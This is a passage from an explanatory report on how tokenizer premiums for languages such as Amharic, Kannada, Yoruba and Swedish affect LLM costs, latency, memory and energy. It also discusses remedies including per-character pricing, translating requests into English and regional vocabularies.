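In the example above, reasoning in the user's language costs $3,000 a month more than reasoning in English, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better answers. A large training experiment in *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) suggests that it doesn't. The paper studies models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem several times and learns from its better attempts. In one part, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base in one language at a time and tested it in 14 languages on very difficult tasks it hadn't seen in training.

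One study compared an "English" reward with a "Native" one, which presumably favour reasoning in English and in the training language. For all nine training languages other than English, the average improvement was larger with the English reward, at about 2.0 percentage points compared with 0.9 for the native reward. For Thai, the improvements were 2.6 and 0.7 points. These are small gains by one fairly small model, but they give developers no reason to pay for reasoning in a language with a high token premium.

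Reasoning seems to help speakers of low-resource languages. In the 2025 version of *The Token Tax*, Lundin and colleagues report that the reasoning models from DeepSeek and OpenAI scored 8 to 12 points higher than other models across subjects, and narrowed the gap between African languages and English. Reasoning also uses more output tokens, so users pay more and wait longer.

A fair comparison would give the model the same number of reasoning tokens in every language and measure accuracy and cost together. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for such a study, sets three token budgets for reasoning and a separate one for the answer. It includes failed attempts in the cost, so a language can't look cheap just because the model stops early. Equal token budgets still hold less content in languages that need more tokens for the same text,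 so the results would combine the effects of the tokenizer and of the model's ability in the language.

### Waiting time and energy

*The African Language Tax* gives a "latency multiplier" of 7.36 for Amharic. This number is the token premium, not a measured delay. Writing the same answer in Amharic would take 7.36 times as long if the model produces tokens at the same speed as in the comparison language. The extra input tokens add less delay, because a model processes its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time.

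The speed per token can differ between languages, however. Many services use a small model to draft several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models for the Global South, cites evidence that tuning the small model to a language makes translation faster. A draft model trained mainly on English would probably guess worse in Amharic, so the large model would accept fewer of its tokens, and the delay would be longer than the extra tokens Amharic needs would cause on their own.

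Longer texts also take up more memory. While it works on a request, a model stores numbers for every token it has read or written, in what engineers call the KV cache. For TinyLlama, a small open model, *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) puts this at about 22 KB per token:

22 layers × 4 heads × 64 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 22,528 bytes.

For a single short request, the cache for a text in a heavily fragmented script is about 14 MB larger than for an English text, which is small compared with the size of the model. With 32 requests at once, the caches take 52 MB for English and 490 MB for the fragmented script. These figures are calculated from token counts, not measured on a running server.

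The cache affects energy use because it takes up memory, which limits how many requests a chip can handle together. A chip uses only somewhat more power for many requests than for one, so sharing it lowers the energy per request. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that long outputs use especially large amounts of energy because they contain more tokens and also leave room for fewer requests at a time.

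Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured how the energy saved by handling requests together shrinks as the context gets longer. They ran models on Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. With 512 tokens of context and 10 output tokens, handling 16 requests together cut the energy per output token by 84%. With about 4,000 tokens of context, the saving was only 15%.

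That eightfold difference in length is about as large as the difference between an English text and its Amharic or N'Ko version with GPT-5's tokenizer. The experiment didn't compare languages, but it suggests that energy use can grow faster than the token count when the premium is high. At a premium of 1.4, the effect would be much smaller.

Vellaisamy and colleagues also found that energy per output token can fall while energy for the whole request rises. Comparing languages by joules per token could therefore make the least efficient language look best, so researchers should compare the energy used to complete the same task.

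When a model runs on a phone or a cheap laptop, extra tokens use up the user's own memory and battery. *Multilinguality at the Edge* reports that memory and battery life limit people in the Global South who run models on their own devices, while connection quality limits those who use online services. Small models also tend to have small context windows. TinyLlama's holds 2,048 tokens, or about 1,528 words of English but only 91 of Kannada, a language of southern India. Kannada packs more meaning into each word, so the gap in content is smaller than the gap in word count, but a 91-word window is still too short to hold most letters.

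### Falling prices

If prices keep falling, the premium may soon amount to very little money. A tenfold price cut would reduce the monthly bills in the example to $100 and $300, and the difference between them from $2,000 to $200. Switching models can already cut costs by as much. At June 2026 prices, the Amharic service cost about a ninth as much on Llama 4 as the English service did on GPT-5.

The ratio would still be 3, but it only hurts a company if its competitors don't face it too. CLEAR's report, as IT之家 summarises it, gives the example of a startup in Bengaluru that may pay more for each request than a rival in Austin. The startup is at a disadvantage if it works in Kannada and sells to the same customers as the rival. If it works in English, it pays no premium, and if it serves Kannada speakers, its local competitors pay the premium too.

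Lower token prices don't remove context limits or delays. The Indian investor Pratyush Choudhury, quoted by IT之家, gives the example of an AI teacher that has to remember a student's past mistakes and the explanations the student has already heard. If this history fills the context window too soon, the teaching gets worse.

But context windows are growing and chips are getting faster, so this reply also has limits. If the window becomes eight times as large, a language with a premium of 3 has more room than English had before. It is still at a disadvantage in tasks that use the whole window, such as tutoring over many months, and in conversations where people notice a few seconds' delay. Cheaper tokens also encourage developers to use more of them. In the example, adding English reasoning to the model's answers raised the cost for the user with a premium of 3 by as much as a 50% price increase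 would have.

The token premium hardly matters for short questions to a cheap model. It matters most to people who run small models on their own devices and to organisations that need a particular expensive model for a language its tokenizer handles badly.

### Charging by character or by content

A provider could charge by the character instead of the token. With GPT-4's tokenizer, this would reduce the price of Shan text from about 15 times that of the same content in English to about 1.4 times. But Chinese users would pay only about a third of the English price for the same content, even though most tokenizers use at least as many tokens for the Chinese version as for the English. Burkert and colleagues found that Chinese, Japanese and Korean take 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English.

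Charging by the character would shift the cost of a bad tokenizer from the user to the provider, which alone can fix it. This cost would differ greatly between providers. Google's tokenizer uses at most 3.4 times as many tokens per character as in English, even for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Mistral's and Nvidia's tokenizers use 10 to 13 times as many for the languages that take the most tokens per character. A provider with such a tokenizer might improve it or drop support for those languages.

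Charging by content would be fairer to users. The provider would divide the number of tokens by the language's premium, so that the same text costs the same in every language. But the premium also depends on the text. If the provider used the Yoruba premium of 2.37 from programming lessons, someone translating a legal text with a premium of 3.14 would still pay 32% more than for the same text in English.

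Other customers would have to cover the difference. If 5% of the content a provider handles has a premium of 3 and the rest has a premium of 1, the average price has to rise by 10%. This increase is modest, but a competitor that still charged by the token could offer English-speaking customers a lower price.

### Published counts

Choudhury wants AI developers to publish what a task of the same difficulty costs in each language, and to commit to measurable improvements for the languages they serve worst. *The African Language Tax* calls on them to publish their vocabularies, or at least the tokens per word in each language. It argues that a developer using Claude can't tell whether a Yoruba prompt takes 1.5 or 7 times as many tokens as the same prompt in English. That overstates the problem, because Anthropic and Google both offer token-counting services, and anyone can use them to compare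 a text with its translation.

Cost per task would be more useful to buyers than token counts. It includes the price per token and the length of the reasoning, and it can't improve just because a tokenizer gets worse at English. But it is harder to measure, because someone has to write equally difficult tasks in each language and grade the answers. Publishing either figure helps customers choose a cheaper model and gives developers a reason to compete.

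### Translating into English first

A developer can also have a cheap model translate each request into English for the main model, then translate the answer back. In the example with a premium of 3, the translator reads 6,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in English, then reads the 500-token answer and writes 1,500. At the main model's prices, translation would cost $5,125 a month on top of $1,000 for the main model, compared with $3,000 for using the main model without translation.

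Translation therefore saves money only if the translator's price per token is less than 39% of the main model's. If it is 10%, the total is about $1,510. For a language with a premium of 1.5, the translator's price would have to be less than 14% of the main model's, so translating is rarely worthwhile for languages like Swedish.

The main model's context window then holds 51 exchanges instead of 17, because everything in it is in English. But the user waits longer. If the translator also writes 100 tokens per second, translating the prompt into English takes 20 seconds, answering it takes 5, and translating the answer back takes 15. The total is 40 seconds, compared with 15 for a direct answer. Translating a long document once and reusing the translation would avoid most of this delay.

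*The African Language Tax* advises against translating when a model is good enough in the user's language, because translation can distort the meaning, especially of cultural and technical references. A model that is bad at Wolof can't make up for it by translating into another language first if it also translates Wolof badly. A separate translation program might work better.

### Regional models and vocabularies

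A vocabulary built for a region's languages can remove much of the premium. Silfverström measured a Swedish premium of about 1.05 with the tokenizer of Viking, an open model built for Nordic languages in 2024. Viking's vocabulary has almost ten times as many entries with the letters å, ä and ö as OpenAI's. Mistral's tokenizer is also European, but its Swedish premium is 1.41. Its vocabulary has about 50% more entries with French letters such as é than OpenAI's, but no more with Nordic letters.

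Lowering GPT-6.1's Swedish premium from 1.35 to 1 would reduce the tokens by only 26%, which may not make up for using an older or weaker model. The possible saving is much larger for Amharic and N'Ko. Qwen 3 has an N'Ko premium of 5.96, while the other ten tokenizers in *The African Language Tax* range from 8.62 to 8.92, even though some of them have far larger vocabularies. The paper estimates, without testing this, that adding 10,000 to 50,000 entries for African languages could lower the N'Ko premium to between 2 and 3. *Multilinguality at the Edge* describes methods that adapt the vocabulary of a finished model without retraining it.

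New entries also need text to train on, and RESPIN, a project in India funded by the Gates Foundation, is one effort to collect more. IT之家 reports that it has gathered texts and read-aloud recordings from native speakers of 38 dialects.
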